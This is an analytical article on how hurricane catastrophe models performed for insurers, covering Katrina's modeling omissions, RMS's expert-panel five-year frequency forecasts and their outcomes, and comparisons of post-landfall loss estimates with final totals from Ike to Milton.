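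Karen Clark later argued that insurers had relied too heavily on the probable maximum loss. She wrote in Carrier Management that it gave them "a false sense of security" and led them to overlook concentrations of property in places that did not affect the figure. Suppose an insurer would lose $500 million in any of several Florida storms with a combined rate of 1.1% a year. It also insures property in Biloxi, Mississippi, where one severe storm has a rate of 0.2% a year. Its 1-in-100-year loss is $500 million. The insurer could keep selling policies in Biloxi until the Mississippi storm would cost it $2 billion, and its 1-in-100-year loss would not change, because that storm is too rare to change it by itself. The model's output would include the $2 billion loss, but the insurer would find it only by looking at individual events or a much longer return period.

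### Surge, levees and flood claims

The models' largest omissions concerned water. The surge reached almost 30 feet on parts of the Mississippi coast. According to Clark in *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Naik, 2025), it did far more damage than the models had assumed for a Category 3 storm. Forecasters later lowered Katrina to that category. A hurricane's category measures its current wind speed, while surge also depends on the storm's earlier strength, its size and the depth of the water offshore.

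The models also did not adequately account for levee failure. Naik writes that they overestimated the levees' strength, while Clark says they did not address breaching at all. The two criticisms are nearly equivalent in practice, since a model that omits breaching treats levees as unbreakable. The danger was well known. The evening before landfall, AIR Worldwide told clients that water would probably overtop some levees, and recalled that Betsy had put parts of the city under seven feet of water. Three hours after landfall, it thought the worst fears of widespread breaching might "go unrealized."

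AIR Worldwide therefore had to estimate the flood by hand. Its first flood modeler, four months into the job, traced the edges of the water on aerial photographs and laid them over elevation maps to calculate depths. In late September, AIR put total water damage at $44 billion, about half of it in New Orleans and the rest from surge along the coast.

Private insurers' share of that $44 billion depended on the wording of their contracts and on how adjusters and courts applied it. Standard home policies covered wind but excluded flood, which was insured by a federal program that paid $16.3 billion. Two weeks after the storm, Kneuer (2005) pointed out at an actuaries' meeting, in *Using Cat Simulation Models After the Loss*, that private policies on cars, cargo and many commercial buildings did cover some flooding. When wind and water had both damaged a house, adjusters had to decide how much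 damage each had caused. Mississippi's attorney general sued over the flood exclusions, and Collins noted that ambiguous cases had traditionally been decided in the policyholder's favor. One industry economist estimated that only about 10% of Mississippi owners had flood insurance, so the rest had reason to attribute their damage to wind.

AIR assumed that private insurers would pay for 10% of all flood and surge damage, or $4.4 billion. RMS put insured losses from the New Orleans flood alone at $15–25 billion. This difference seems to account for most of the gap between the two firms' totals, and it had little to do with wind speeds or buildings.

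### Repair costs and closed businesses

Repair costs rise when thousands of owners need roofers and plywood at the same time, an effect called demand surge. AIR's software allowed for it before Katrina. On August 26, AIR warned in Claims Journal that contractors were still repairing damage from the four hurricanes of 2004, which could make repairs after Katrina more expensive. AIR's staff later concluded that the demand surge factors used at the time were inadequate.

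Scarcity may not have been the main reason costs rose. Lorsolo and Ramanathan found no large jump in labor prices in Louisiana or Mississippi in the second half of 2005, because so many people had left and rebuilding was slow. Delay also raised costs, since houses stood in dirty water for weeks and grew mold. RMS began to use the broader term "loss amplification," which also covers overworked adjusters who settle claims too generously and political pressure to pay for excluded damage. A model that attributes the whole increase to wages and materials may produce the right total for one disaster but will give misleading results for another where rebuilding starts quickly.

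Insurers also paid large claims for lost income at hotels with little damage. AIR employees telephoned hotels to find out why, and learned that many had stayed shut because the whole region had closed down. AIR's model calculated lost income from damage to the insured building, so it could not account for these claims. Collins estimated business interruption losses at $6–9 billion, about 15% of his total.

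### The data insurers supplied

In November 2005, AIR Worldwide published a review of exposure data from companies with more than half of the American property market. Nine out of ten commercial properties were recorded with replacement values below the estimates of AIR's construction specialists. Company averages ranged from 20% to 80% of the specialists' estimates. A model using the worst company's values would calculate about a fifth of the true damage.

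Some insurers had entered the policy's coverage limit as the building's value. If a $10 million hotel has a $5 million limit and suffers 40% damage, the insurer owes $4 million before any deductible, but a model given $5 million as the hotel's value calculates a loss of only $2 million. Other policies covered many buildings but listed only one address, often the headquarters. Most companies were missing the building's construction type or use for more than a third of their policies.

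The best-known mistake was insurers' miscoding of the floating casinos at Biloxi. A casino on a barge can break loose in a surge, and a vulnerability function for an ordinary building on land does not account for that. But the casinos were too few to explain losses across two states, and Clark has objected to explanations that cite only them.

Bad data can raise or lower the modeled loss. Lalonde altered the records of a sample portfolio and recalculated its 1-in-100-year loss in *Data Quality and the Impact on Catastrophe Modeling* (2007). Using policy limits as property values lowered the loss by 7%, and removing the construction type lowered it by 13%. Removing the use of each building raised it by 31%, because the software's default assumed more vulnerable buildings than the real ones. Undervaluation is therefore a better explanation for the shortfall than blank fields.

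### AIR's estimates against claims by state

Lalonde's 2006 presentation compared AIR's estimates with the PCS totals at the time. AIR's figures included 30% for demand surge, and dividing them by 1.3 gives AIR's September total of $26.1 billion.

| State | AIR with 30% added | AIR without it | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | $20.8 billion | $16.0 billion | $24.3 billion |
| Mississippi | $10.8 billion | $8.3 billion | $12.1 billion |
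| Alabama | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Florida | $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Other | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Total | $34.0 billion | $26.1 billion | $38.1 billion |

With the 30% included, AIR's total was 11% too low, but its estimates for Alabama and Florida were more than 40% too high. Without it, its estimates were close in those two states and about a third too low in Louisiana and Mississippi, where the water did most of its damage. This suggests that the estimates left out something specific to the two worst-hit states, most likely water, although weak buildings may have contributed. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inferior Building Codes Meant Greater Damage*, RMS concluded that Gulf Coast buildings were more vulnerable to wind than similar ones in Florida, where the building code was stricter.

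The totals are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed. If AIR's wind estimate and its 30% for demand surge were right, the final PCS count of $41 billion implies that private insurers paid for about 22% of the water damage instead of 10%. With no demand surge, the share would be 44%.

### Who was right

In the autumn of 2005, RMS and AIR both blamed insurers' data. An RMS executive called the data "outdated, incomplete, poorly resolved and miscoded." AIR had an interest in this explanation because it sold property valuations as well as models, but others support its main finding. ProgramBusiness' *Katrina Drove Criticism, Change and Innovation in Cat Models* reports that State Farm, the country's largest home insurer, said the models worked well for its policies. Insurers had more accurate values for homes than for commercial property, and commercial losses in Katrina were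 probably larger than residential ones.

AIR calculated the industry estimates from its own property database, however, so bad data cannot explain why they were too low, but the missing causes of loss can. Clark, who ran AIR when it published its data review, later called the criticism of the models "partly justified" and said their loss estimates for the Gulf had been too low. Her argument about the probable maximum loss concerns a separate mistake, which would have left some insurers short of reinsurance even with perfect data and a perfect model.

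Lalonde defended the models as guides to relative risk, whose results users must adjust to get absolute losses. But insurers need absolute losses when they buy reinsurance. Omitting levee failure also distorts relative risk, because it understates the risk to a house below sea level in New Orleans compared with one on high ground in Alabama.

Even so, Collins reported in December 2005 that no insurer had failed, though losses had exceeded some companies' reinsurance limits. He expected reinsurers to bear about half the cost. Modeling partly explains the contrast with Andrew, but so does the capital that reinsurers had raised since 1992.

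### What modelers and insurers changed

AIR built a new surge model that includes the cause earlier models left out, levee failure. It estimates how likely each New Orleans levee is to fail at various water levels. Lorsolo and Ramanathan used it to rerun Katrina with 2014 property values and the city's new $14.5 billion flood defenses. Insurers would lose $46 billion if the defenses held and $59 billion if they failed. The failure probabilities rest largely on engineering judgment, because the new defenses have no record of failures to check them against. A 10% chance of failure would add $1.3 billion to insurers' expected loss from such a storm, and a 50% chance would add $6.5 billion.

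Modelers also revised their vulnerability functions and treatment of business interruption, and introduced five-year hurricane rates. Insurers began to monitor and cap how much property they covered in vulnerable areas, according to WTW's *20 years after Hurricane Katrina* (2025). A cap on total insured value in Biloxi limits an insurer's losses there even if the model misestimates the storm surge.

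Commercial data improved much less. Clark told Naik in 2025 that its poor quality was still "astounding", and she pointed out that correcting a building's value upward is likely to raise the premium. A client shopping for cheap cover has little reason to offer the correction, and an insurer that insists on it may lose the business.

Modelers still could not be sure they had included every important cause of loss, and later disasters exposed further omissions. One way to look for omissions is to ask how a past disaster could have turned out worse. Betsy's flood would have been a natural starting point for New Orleans. WTW found that insurers still did not do this systematically, and rated their preparedness for such foreseeable surprises two out of five.

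## Expert forecasts of hurricane frequency after the 2005 season

Katrina exposed faults in how the models calculated damage. The 2004 and 2005 seasons, which together cost insurers more than $80 billion, also made modelers doubt their estimates of how often hurricanes strike. In 2006 RMS, AIR and EQECAT each introduced a forecast of hurricane frequency for 2006 to 2010 as an alternative to the average since about 1900. All three forecasts were well above that average. RMS based its forecast on a meeting of four scientists and recommended it for all standard uses, so it took most of the blame when few hurricanes came.

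### The October 2005 meeting

The Atlantic had averaged 8.2 hurricanes a year since 1995, compared with 6.1 a year since 1950. Lonfat and colleagues, writing for RMS, argued that the long-term average would therefore understate the risk over the next few years. They chose a five-year horizon partly because it smooths out the effect of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that suppresses Atlantic hurricanes, and because it covers the period for which most insurers plan.

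Scientists agreed that the Atlantic was active but disagreed about why. Some attributed the activity to a natural cycle in ocean temperatures that would eventually reverse, and others to continuing global warming. Landfall counts could not settle the question, so RMS used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgments into numbers. Engineers already used it for earthquakes, but it was rare in meteorology. Researchers have since applied it to the risk of catastrophes caused by AI.

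The four scientists who met in Bermuda were James Elsner of Florida State University, Kerry Emanuel of MIT, Thomas Knutson of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and Mark Saunders of University College London. RMS asked them how many hurricanes to expect over the next five years in the Atlantic, on the American coast and in the Caribbean, and how long the busy period would last. All four expected it to last at least another 10 to 15 years.

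For the whole Atlantic, the scientists settled on a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the years since 1995 and 10% on the years since 1950. This gave 3.9 major hurricanes (Category 3 or above) a year.

Each scientist gave the probability that landfall activity would exceed various benchmarks, including the long-term average and the average since 1995. RMS converted these probabilities into yearly rates by assuming that landfalls follow a Poisson distribution. For example, a 72% chance of nine or more landfalls in five years implies a rate of 2.1 a year. RMS then averaged the scientists' rates in two ways, once with equal weights and once with more weight on scientists whose own answers varied less. The results differed by only a few percent.

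| Landfalls per year in the United States | All hurricanes | Major hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 1900–2005 | 1.70 | 0.66 |
| Average, 1995–2005 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Scientists' forecast, 2006–2010 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Lonfat and colleagues report that the scientists' individual estimates varied by about 10% for all hurricanes and by less than 5% for major ones. But the 1995–2005 average for major hurricanes comes from about ten storms, and the standard error on a count of ten is about a third of the total. The scientists were looking at those same storms and answering questions about the same benchmarks, so their estimates could easily have been similar but inaccurate.

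RMS also checked the scientists' forecast of 0.9 major hurricane landfalls a year against the historical record. Since 1950, about 27% of major Atlantic hurricanes had reached the American coast at that strength, and 27% of 3.9 major hurricanes a year is about one. But from 1995 to 2003, during the busy period, the share was only about 10%, which would have given a forecast of 0.4 a year, well below the long-term average. RMS assumed that the share would return to normal but that the number of storms in the Atlantic would not. That was a reasonable guess, but the check depended on it and so could not independently confirm the forecast.

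### From storm counts to losses

The new rates raised expected losses by more than they raised the expected number of storms. In March 2006, RMS announced that average annual losses would rise by 40% in the Gulf, Florida and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% farther north, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006). The forecast raised the total number of landfalls by about 24%, but the number of major hurricanes, which do most of the damage, by about 36%. RMS forecast some of the largest increases for Florida's heavily built-up east coast.

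Probable maximum losses rose less, by 15% to 25% at return periods of 50 to 100 years. Raising every event's rate by 35% raises the average annual loss by 35%, but the new 1-in-100-year loss is only as large as the old 1-in-135-year loss. The difference between the old 1-in-100-year and 1-in-135-year losses depends on how steep the exceedance curve is.

Insurers and reinsurers began using the higher figures before RMS released the model in May 2006. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, an investigation for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune (St. John, 2010), found that at least half a dozen reinsurers were using the figures to price contracts by January. State Farm added a $1.5 billion "frequency adjustment" to its potential hurricane losses, and Allstate raised its loss estimates by 41%.

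St. John's best-known claim is that the change created an $82 billion gap between the capital insurers had and the capital they needed. The figure combines two sources. A.M. Best, a rating agency, had decided to test insurers against two 1-in-100-year hurricanes in a row, with losses calculated from the five-year model. According to a confidential RMS presentation, that model raised the expected cost of a major hurricane by $55 billion. Applying this increase to A.M. Best's test gave the $82 billion.

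The scientists' forecast probably accounts for only part of this gap. If the $55 billion refers to a 1-in-100-year storm, and the new frequencies raised such losses by 15% to 25%, the old loss would have to have been between $220 billion and $370 billion for the forecast to explain the whole gap. By comparison, Collins had estimated that a repeat of the 1926 Miami hurricane would cost $65 billion. Other revisions RMS made to its model after Katrina, such as changes to its vulnerability functions, could explain much of the increase.

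The $82 billion was also a capital requirement, not an amount homeowners had to pay. In *Risk modellers take flak*, the trade magazine editor Loney (2010) called it "ludicrous" to blame all the price increases after Katrina on a model change, because the storm had depleted reinsurers' capital and would have pushed prices up anyway. He disclosed that his magazine and RMS had the same ultimate owner. St. John also accepted that Floridians would have paid more without the new model.

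### What the scientists said later

Two of the four scientists later expressed doubts about the forecast. Elsner told St. John that they had been "just winging it" and that he had grown uneasy when he realized RMS wanted numbers to put into its software. Emanuel said he had been "a little mystified" by the exercise and had come to doubt any five-year prediction of major hurricanes. Knutson stood by his estimate, and Saunders did not respond to her questions.

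RMS's own paper supports some of these complaints. Lonfat and colleagues write that a proper elicitation has an independent facilitator and a panel that represents the full range of scientific opinion. RMS supplied the mediator itself and invited four people, all of whom, according to St. John, already believed hurricane activity was increasing. They also write that an elicitation should produce a distribution of opinions, not a consensus on one model, but RMS needed a single rate for each class of storm and averaged the answers to get it.

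The scientists did not decide where the extra storms would strike. In March 2006, RMS said that, based on the experts' perspective, the increases would be highest in the Gulf, Florida and the Southeast. The Royal Gazette's *RMS denies its computer models are based on 'faulty science'* quotes Knutson as saying, "I didn't make any such statement." Elsner had wanted to discuss location because his research suggested activity would shift north toward the Carolinas, but the mediator told him there was no time. Lonfat and colleagues confirm that the meeting left regional questions to RMS's researchers. Their results were closer to Elsner's view than St. John suggests, since the Carolinas and Georgia were among the areas with the largest increases. Still, no panel had endorsed the regional forecasts that insurers were buying.

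Elsner's surprise at how RMS would use his numbers may have resulted from a deliberate precaution. RMS gave the scientists no information about how hurricane rates affect financial results, and later said it had kept them at a distance from the commercial consequences. Withholding this information protects a panel from the temptation to aim for a convenient answer. But a scientist who knows that a number will affect the price of insurance for millions of homes may be more careful about giving it, or may refuse to.

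Consumer groups accused RMS of colluding with insurers, which the company denied, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007). RMS told the Herald-Tribune that it had no commercial advantage in overstating risk. Its clients' interests did conflict to some extent, because higher modeled losses help reinsurers charge more, while insurers that buy reinsurance have to pay those prices and may not be able to pass them on. Florida's reviewers also doubted how RMS chose and questioned its experts, and they never accepted the near-term model for residential rates.

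### AIR, EQECAT and the later panels

AIR forecast Atlantic temperatures for the next five years and used a statistical relationship between temperature and hurricanes to estimate the risk on each part of the coast. Its 2006 forecast raised estimated annual losses by 40%, the same as RMS's nationwide figure, but AIR told clients that its standard long-term model was still more credible. EQECAT's increases were between 35% and 37%. These figures come from a review by Karen Clark in Risk Management (2009), an actuaries' newsletter, published after she had left AIR.

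The three sources of these similar totals were not fully independent. Clark reports that Emanuel and Elsner, two of RMS's four experts, had also reviewed AIR's method. The modelers were also all responding to the same two destructive seasons, and to clients who wanted an explanation for them.

In 2007 AIR Worldwide replaced its forecast with an alternative event set based on all the years since 1900 in which the Atlantic was warmer than average. The new set raised modeled annual losses by 16% and was not a prediction about the next five years. AIR's *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk* (2015) gives the reasons for the change. Ocean temperatures are hard to forecast, and they explain less than 1% of the variation in American landfalls. A storm's path depends largely on winds that nobody can predict more than a few days ahead. There is also some evidence that storms form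 farther east when the Atlantic is unusually warm, which gives them more chance to turn north before they reach the United States.

RMS held a larger, full-day meeting in October 2006. Emanuel, Knutson and Saunders returned, and four new experts joined them. RMS said Elsner could not come because he was working for a competitor. The results were within 1% or 2% of the first panel's on most key measures. This agreement did little to confirm the first panel's results, because three of the seven experts had served on both panels and all seven saw the results of statistical models that RMS had built since the first meeting.

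In 2008, RMS changed the experts' task. Seven experts met in Miami, where the statistician Tony O'Hagan gave each of them 30 tiddlywinks to distribute among 39 forecasting models according to how much they trusted each one. The combined result lowered the estimated rate of major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. One of the experts, Roger Pielke of the University of Colorado, later weighted the same models with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. He concluded that he and his colleagues had been of no more use to RMS than "a bunch of monkeys." His experiment suggests that the result depended largely on which models were on the list, and less on how the experts weighted them. When experts spread their tiddlywinks over many models, the weighted average is bound to be close to the plain average.

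Insurers also accepted the reduction more slowly than they had the increase. RMS told clients about the lower rate in April 2009, too late for many of that year's reinsurance contracts. A broker told St. John that many underwriters "set aside" the change.

### The outcome for 2006 to 2010

No hurricane struck the United States in 2006, 2009 or 2010. One struck in 2007 and three in 2008, and none of the four was a major hurricane at landfall. The table combines RMS's published rates with loss totals that Clark's consulting firm calculated, as reported by PropertyCasualty360.

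| 2006–2010 | Landfalls | Major landfalls | Insured losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS forecast | 10.5 | 4.5 | $67.2 billion |
| EQECAT forecast | Not published | Not published | $68.2 billion |
| AIR forecast | Not published | Not published | $60.4 billion |
| Long-term average | 8.5 | 3.3 | About $50 billion |
| Actual | 4 | 0 | $15.2 billion |

The forecasts were more than $45 billion too high, but the long-term average was also about $35 billion too high. Most of the forecasts' error therefore came from an unusually quiet five-year period, which neither approach predicted.

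Clark's interim tables for 2006 to 2008 exaggerate RMS's error in storm counts. She believed the modelers had not published landfall forecasts, so she applied their percentage increases in losses to the average number of hurricanes. This gave RMS a forecast of 7.2 landfalls in three years, but RMS's published rate of 2.1 a year gives 6.3. The actual number was four, slightly below the long-term average of 5.1.

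Clark and AIR both had a commercial interest in criticizing RMS. Clark's firm advised insurers on how to use catastrophe models and promoted its own alternative to the probable maximum loss, and AIR competed directly with RMS. Their conflict of interest matters more for how they presented the results than for the landfall counts, which anyone can check against the official record. In its 2015 review, AIR called the forecasts an "overreaction" and praised its own "measured approach," though its 2006 forecast had overestimated losses by almost as much as RMS's. AIR also published the review after nine years with only eight American landfalls, when any forecast of high activity would have looked bad.

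### How much four landfalls can prove

St. John wrote that the new model "called for at least 11 hurricanes" by the end of 2010. In fact, 10.5 was an average over many possible five-year periods, and a correct model would still sometimes produce far fewer. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *n* landfalls when the expected number is *m*:

P(*n*) = e^(−*m*) *m*ⁿ / *n*!

Four or fewer landfalls was an unlikely result under both RMS's forecast and the long-term rate. The chance was 2% with the 10.5 landfalls RMS expected, which is low enough for many scientific fields to reject a hypothesis, and 7% with the 8.5 expected at the long-term rate.

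An insurer choosing between the two rates should compare how well each predicted what happened. The chance of exactly four landfalls is 1.4% at RMS's rate and 4.4% at the long-term rate, so the outcome favors the long-term rate by about 3 to 1. Because none of the four was major, the ratio rises to about 4 to 1. An insurer that considered the two forecasts equally likely at first should now lean toward the long-term average, but one that began with strong reasons to believe RMS could reasonably remain undecided. If hurricanes come in clusters, as the Florida record hints, quiet spells are more common than the Poisson distribution implies, and the evidence against RMS is probably weaker.

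More years of data would help only slowly. Suppose the true rate is 1.7 landfalls a year and a rival model forecasts 2.1 every year. Each additional year improves the odds in favor of the correct rate by about 4% on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 70 years.

### Pielke's argument that skill cannot be shown

A forecast has skill if it is more accurate than the long-term record alone. Pielke, in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (2009), argues that for decades nobody will be able to tell whether a five-year landfall forecast has skill or was right by luck, because there are many competing forecasts and too little data.

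He compares the situation to a confidence trick. A swindler sends predictions for a football match to 65,536 people, telling half of them that one team will win and the other half that its opponent will. Each week he repeats this with only the people who received the correct prediction. After eight weeks, 256 people have seen eight correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the ninth. Hurricane forecasters produce a similar range of predictions, though without intending to deceive. RMS researchers had published 20 models whose forecasts for the following years ran from 8% below the long-term average to 43% above it. Whatever happened, at least one model was almost certain to predict better than the long-term average, and its users could not tell whether this was due to skill or luck.

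Researchers can try many relationships and keep the ones that fit past data, so a good fit does not solve this problem. Pielke found a correlation of 0.33 between the number of goals in England's FA Cup final and the damage from that year's hurricanes. Ocean temperature is a far more plausible cause, but the data are just as sparse.

Pielke also doubted that better forecasts of Atlantic storms would help much in predicting landfalls. He found that someone who knew exactly how many named storms would form each year from 2000 to 2008, and assumed that the usual proportion would strike the United States as hurricanes, would have beaten the long-term average in only five of the nine years. The increase in Atlantic storms had come mainly in the far east of the basin, a long way from the American coast. In 2010, one of the busiest Atlantic seasons on record, no hurricane reached the United States.

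He recommended that insurers start from the historical record and treat any departure from it as a hedge, which they might choose out of caution or trust in certain experts. This approach lets everyone see which part of a price comes from data and which from judgment. An insurer could still have good reasons to charge more than the record implies.

RMS researchers objected that failing to detect a change in landfall rates does not show that the rates have stayed the same. Pielke replied that a change too small to detect matters little in practice. But a 24% increase in landfalls would matter a great deal to an insurer and, by the calculation above, could take most of a century to detect. Using the long-term average also relies on the untested assumption that the next five years will resemble the last hundred. Still, Pielke's argument undermines RMS's decision to recommend its forecast for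 all standard uses, because the evidence was too weak to show that the forecast was better than the average it replaced.

### Models weighted by past performance

By late 2010, RMS had stopped using expert panels to set its rates. It now combines 13 statistical models and gives more weight to those that would have predicted past periods more accurately. Some of the models assume that the Atlantic alternates between busy and quiet phases. Others predict landfalls from ocean temperatures. The rest attribute the quiet 1970s and 1980s to air pollution and assume that it is unlikely to return to those levels.

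This removes the experts' influence over the weights, but modelers still choose which models to include. Testing models on the past also differs from forecasting, because their builders already knew what had happened.

In April 2017, RMS released a forecast for 2017 to 2021 that put hurricane landfalls below the long-term average for the first time, by 1% for all hurricanes and 6% for major ones. Its estimate of average annual losses was 16% lower than in the previous forecast. Atlantic activity had been weak from 2012 to 2015, and the models based on alternating phases of activity detected the start of a quiet period. Harvey, Irma and Maria struck a few months after the release. Their insured losses, including those in the Caribbean, made up more than 60% of the world's insured disaster losses that year.

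RMS's *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* gives two reasons why RMS kept the forecast. One season might be an anomaly, and the forecast still put the chance of very large losses above the long-term level, because warm water could make storms stronger even if there were fewer of them. RMS also published calculations of how the 2018 season would affect its next forecast. A quiet season would keep the rate below average, but a single major hurricane landfall in the United States would remove the apparent shift to a quiet phase and push the rate slightly above average. Hurricane Michael made landfall in Florida that October as a Category 5 storm.

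If one storm can reverse a model's conclusion about which phase the Atlantic is in, the evidence for that conclusion was weak. RMS raised its estimated hurricane rates after two destructive seasons, just before a lull, and lowered them after several quiet ones, just before another destructive season. Two misses are too small a sample to show that such forecasts usually fail, just as four landfalls were too small a sample to draw conclusions from. But a method that responds strongly to the last few seasons will tend to be wrong whenever those seasons were exceptional.

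### The Met Office forecast for 2020 to 2024

The strongest reply to Pielke comes from climate models that start with the measured state of the oceans and atmosphere and calculate how they will change. Smith et al. (2010) found that such models could predict the frequency of Atlantic storms several years ahead. Their result was for the whole Atlantic, where there are many more storms to test against than on the American coast.

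The UK's Met Office worked with the broker Willis Towers Watson to make a forecast for insurers using this approach. Lockwood, Dunstone and colleagues (2023), in *A Decadal Climate Service for Insurance*, combined four climate models, each run ten times from conditions in November 2019, to predict how warm the main hurricane-forming region would be compared with the rest of the tropics. They used past data to convert this difference into estimates of hurricane activity and US damage, rather than counting simulated hurricanes. Warmth elsewhere in the tropics matters because it makes the air over the Atlantic more stable and strengthens winds that tear storms apart.

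The forecast measured activity by accumulated cyclone energy, which adds up the squared wind speeds of all storms at six-hour intervals. Lockwood and colleagues predicted an average of 145 a year for 2020 to 2024, with a 75% chance of a value between 110 and 180. The Met Office recorded 179, 144, 95, 144 and 162 in the five seasons, which also average 145. The version originally issued to insurers predicted 150, according to the Global Ocean Observing System's article *Impressive accuracy in multi-year Met Office hurricane predictions*.

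The damage forecast was less exact but still fairly accurate. Its central estimate was $230 billion over five years, with a 75% range of $100 billion to $475 billion. Damage had already reached $260 billion by the end of 2023, and Colorado State University (2024) put preliminary damage from the five American landfalls of 2024 at about $100 billion. The total of roughly $360 billion is well above the central estimate but inside the range.

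Assuming that activity would stay at its 2015 to 2019 average of 134 would have worked almost as well for predicting activity, with an error of only 8%. The Met Office has better evidence from its test on periods since 1960, in which the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for repeating the previous five years. Lockwood and colleagues warn that 0.77 may be too high because two errors happened to cancel out in recent years. Their models predicted the temperature difference poorly, and the usual link between that difference and hurricanes weakened. Treating the two steps separately gives correlations of 0.47 for activity and 0.31 for damage.

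Even the higher figures would not solve the insurer's main problem. Andrew and Katrina did not fit the relationship between temperature and damage, so Lockwood and colleagues removed them from the data and added extreme storms back at random, at a fixed rate of two every 60 years. The forecast therefore does not show whether such a storm is more likely in the next five years than in any other five. It also covers only total damage to the United States, so an insurer cannot use it to compare the risk in Texas with the risk in Florida.

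### Current practice

Most of the industry's models now use the long-term average, although some also offer adjusted versions. RMS, now part of Moody's, still provides both a long-term and a five-year rate. In 2021, Waters's *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* described RMS as the only modeling firm offering a five-year forecast. RMS raised that forecast for 2021 to 2025, after the record number of storms in 2020. Reinsurance News reported that RMS has since released Version 25 of its hurricane model, again with both rates.

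According to Insurance Insider ILS's *RMS resets to long-term base case for hurricane bonds*, RMS has also replaced the five-year rate with the long-term rate as its base case for hurricane catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose principal if a defined disaster occurs. Waters presents the choice between the two rates as the client's, though some states require the historical average in rate filings. An insurer in one of those states may have to justify its premiums with one hurricane frequency while its reinsurer prices the reinsurance with another.

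## How model estimates have compared with losses since 2008

Within days of a large disaster, modeling firms publish estimates of what it will cost insurers. Like AIR's fax during Andrew, these estimates test a model's winds, damage curves and property data, but not its assumed storm frequencies. For six hurricanes between 2008 and 2024, half of the ranges firms published after landfall contained the later loss total. Firms underestimated the losses from Ike and Helene, while some expected Milton to cost about twice what it did.

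### Six hurricanes

Loss estimates made before landfall can be extremely wide. The day before Hurricane Ike reached Texas in September 2008, AIR Worldwide's *Pre-Landfall 4* gave a 90% interval of $150 million to $15 billion. Insurance Journal's *Early Estimates of Ike Damage* (2008) collected the much narrower ranges that modeling firms published next. Five weeks later, RMS (2008) raised its estimate from $7–12 billion to $13–21 billion, including $1–3 billion for offshore property. PCS, which compiles industry totals, put the final onshore loss at $12.5 billion, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *PCS' $12.5bn final Ike estimate triggers ILWs and cat futures*.

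The firms do not all count the same losses. For Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in 2022, Verisk (2022) left out lawsuits and federal flood insurance, and warned that these losses could push the total above $60 billion. Karen Clark & Company (KCC) included lawsuits and higher repair prices, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Carrier Management (2022) reported that CoreLogic, a property data company, estimated $28–47 billion for Florida alone, so its range cannot be compared directly with the national count of $49.4 billion given in Insurance Insider ILS's *PCS Ian loss estimate inches up but remains sub-$50bn*.

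Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck Florida within two weeks of each other in 2024. CoreLogic roughly tripled its pre-landfall estimate for Helene, according to Insurance Journal's *Update on Helene Loss Estimates* (2024), while Verisk (2024) published a lower range. Claims Journal's *Moody’s Says Insured Losses for Helene and Milton to Hit $35B-Plus* (2024) gives KCC's estimate for Milton and Moody's RMS's range for both storms. PCS most recently estimated losses of $17.1 billion for Milton and $32.4 billion for both storms, which leaves $15.3 billion for Helene (Insurance Insider, *PCS cuts its Hurricane Milton loss estimate to $17.1bn*).

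| Hurricane | Firm and date of estimate | Estimate | Latest total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ike (2008) | RMS, September 17 | $7–12 billion | $12.5 billion | Too low |
| | AIR, by September 22 | $8–12 billion | | Too low |
| | EQECAT, by September 22 | $8–18 billion | | Within range |
| | RMS, October 24, onshore part | $12–18 billion | | Within range |
| Irma (2017) | AIR, September 15 | $32–50 billion | About $33 billion | Within range |
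| Maria (2017) | AIR, revised late 2017 | $27–48 billion | About $30 billion | Within range |
| Ian (2022) | KCC, September 30 | $63 billion | $49.4 billion | Too high |
| | Verisk, October 3 | $42–57 billion | | Within range |
| Helene (2024) | CoreLogic, October 4 | $10.5–17.5 billion | $15.3 billion | Within range |
| | Verisk, October 8 | $6–11 billion | | Too low |
| | Moody's RMS, week of October 7 | $8–14 billion | | Too low |
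| Milton (2024) | KCC, October 14 | $36 billion | $17.1 billion | Too high |
| | Verisk, October 16 | $30–50 billion | | Too high |
| Helene and Milton | Moody's RMS, October 14 | $35–55 billion | $32.4 billion | Too high |

The Irma range is the sum of AIR Worldwide's figures for the United States and the Caribbean. The Maria range covers only the Caribbean, and AIR Worldwide's *Hurricane Maria* says the firm had lowered the top of that range after reviewing the storm's strength over Puerto Rico. The totals for both storms include some government flood insurance, so AIR's success with Irma is marginal.

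Of the twelve ranges, six contained the total, four were too low and two were too high. KCC's two single figures were both too high. According to AIR Worldwide's *Real-Time Catastrophe Loss Estimates*, its ranges for Hurricane Isaac in 2012 represented 90% confidence. If the table's six ranges from AIR and its successor Verisk had the same confidence level, about five should have contained the total, but only three did. The chance of three or more misses would be under 2% if the storms were independent. The six storms are not a random sample, because they were chosen for the quality of their records, but the result suggests that the ranges were too narrow.

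Omitted causes of loss explain some of the underestimates. Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope* describes a study of major hurricanes since 2004 by JLT Re, a reinsurance broker. Modelers did fairly well on storms that caused moderate wind losses but badly on Katrina, Ike and Sandy (which flooded parts of New York in 2012), because losses outside the models made up a large share of the cost. Omissions cannot explain the overestimate for Milton. Verisk's range left out lawsuits and claims-handling costs, according to Insurance Journal (2024), and including them would have raised it further.

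Poor early data can also make a good model seem inaccurate. *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* (2019), by another reinsurance broker, Guy Carpenter, finds that real-time estimates worldwide were too low more often than too high. Surveyors can see a missing roof from the street but not damage inside the walls. Official wind speeds can also change after a storm. Six months after Hurricane Michael, the National Hurricane Center raised its estimate of the storm's wind speed at landfall from 155 to 160 miles an hour.

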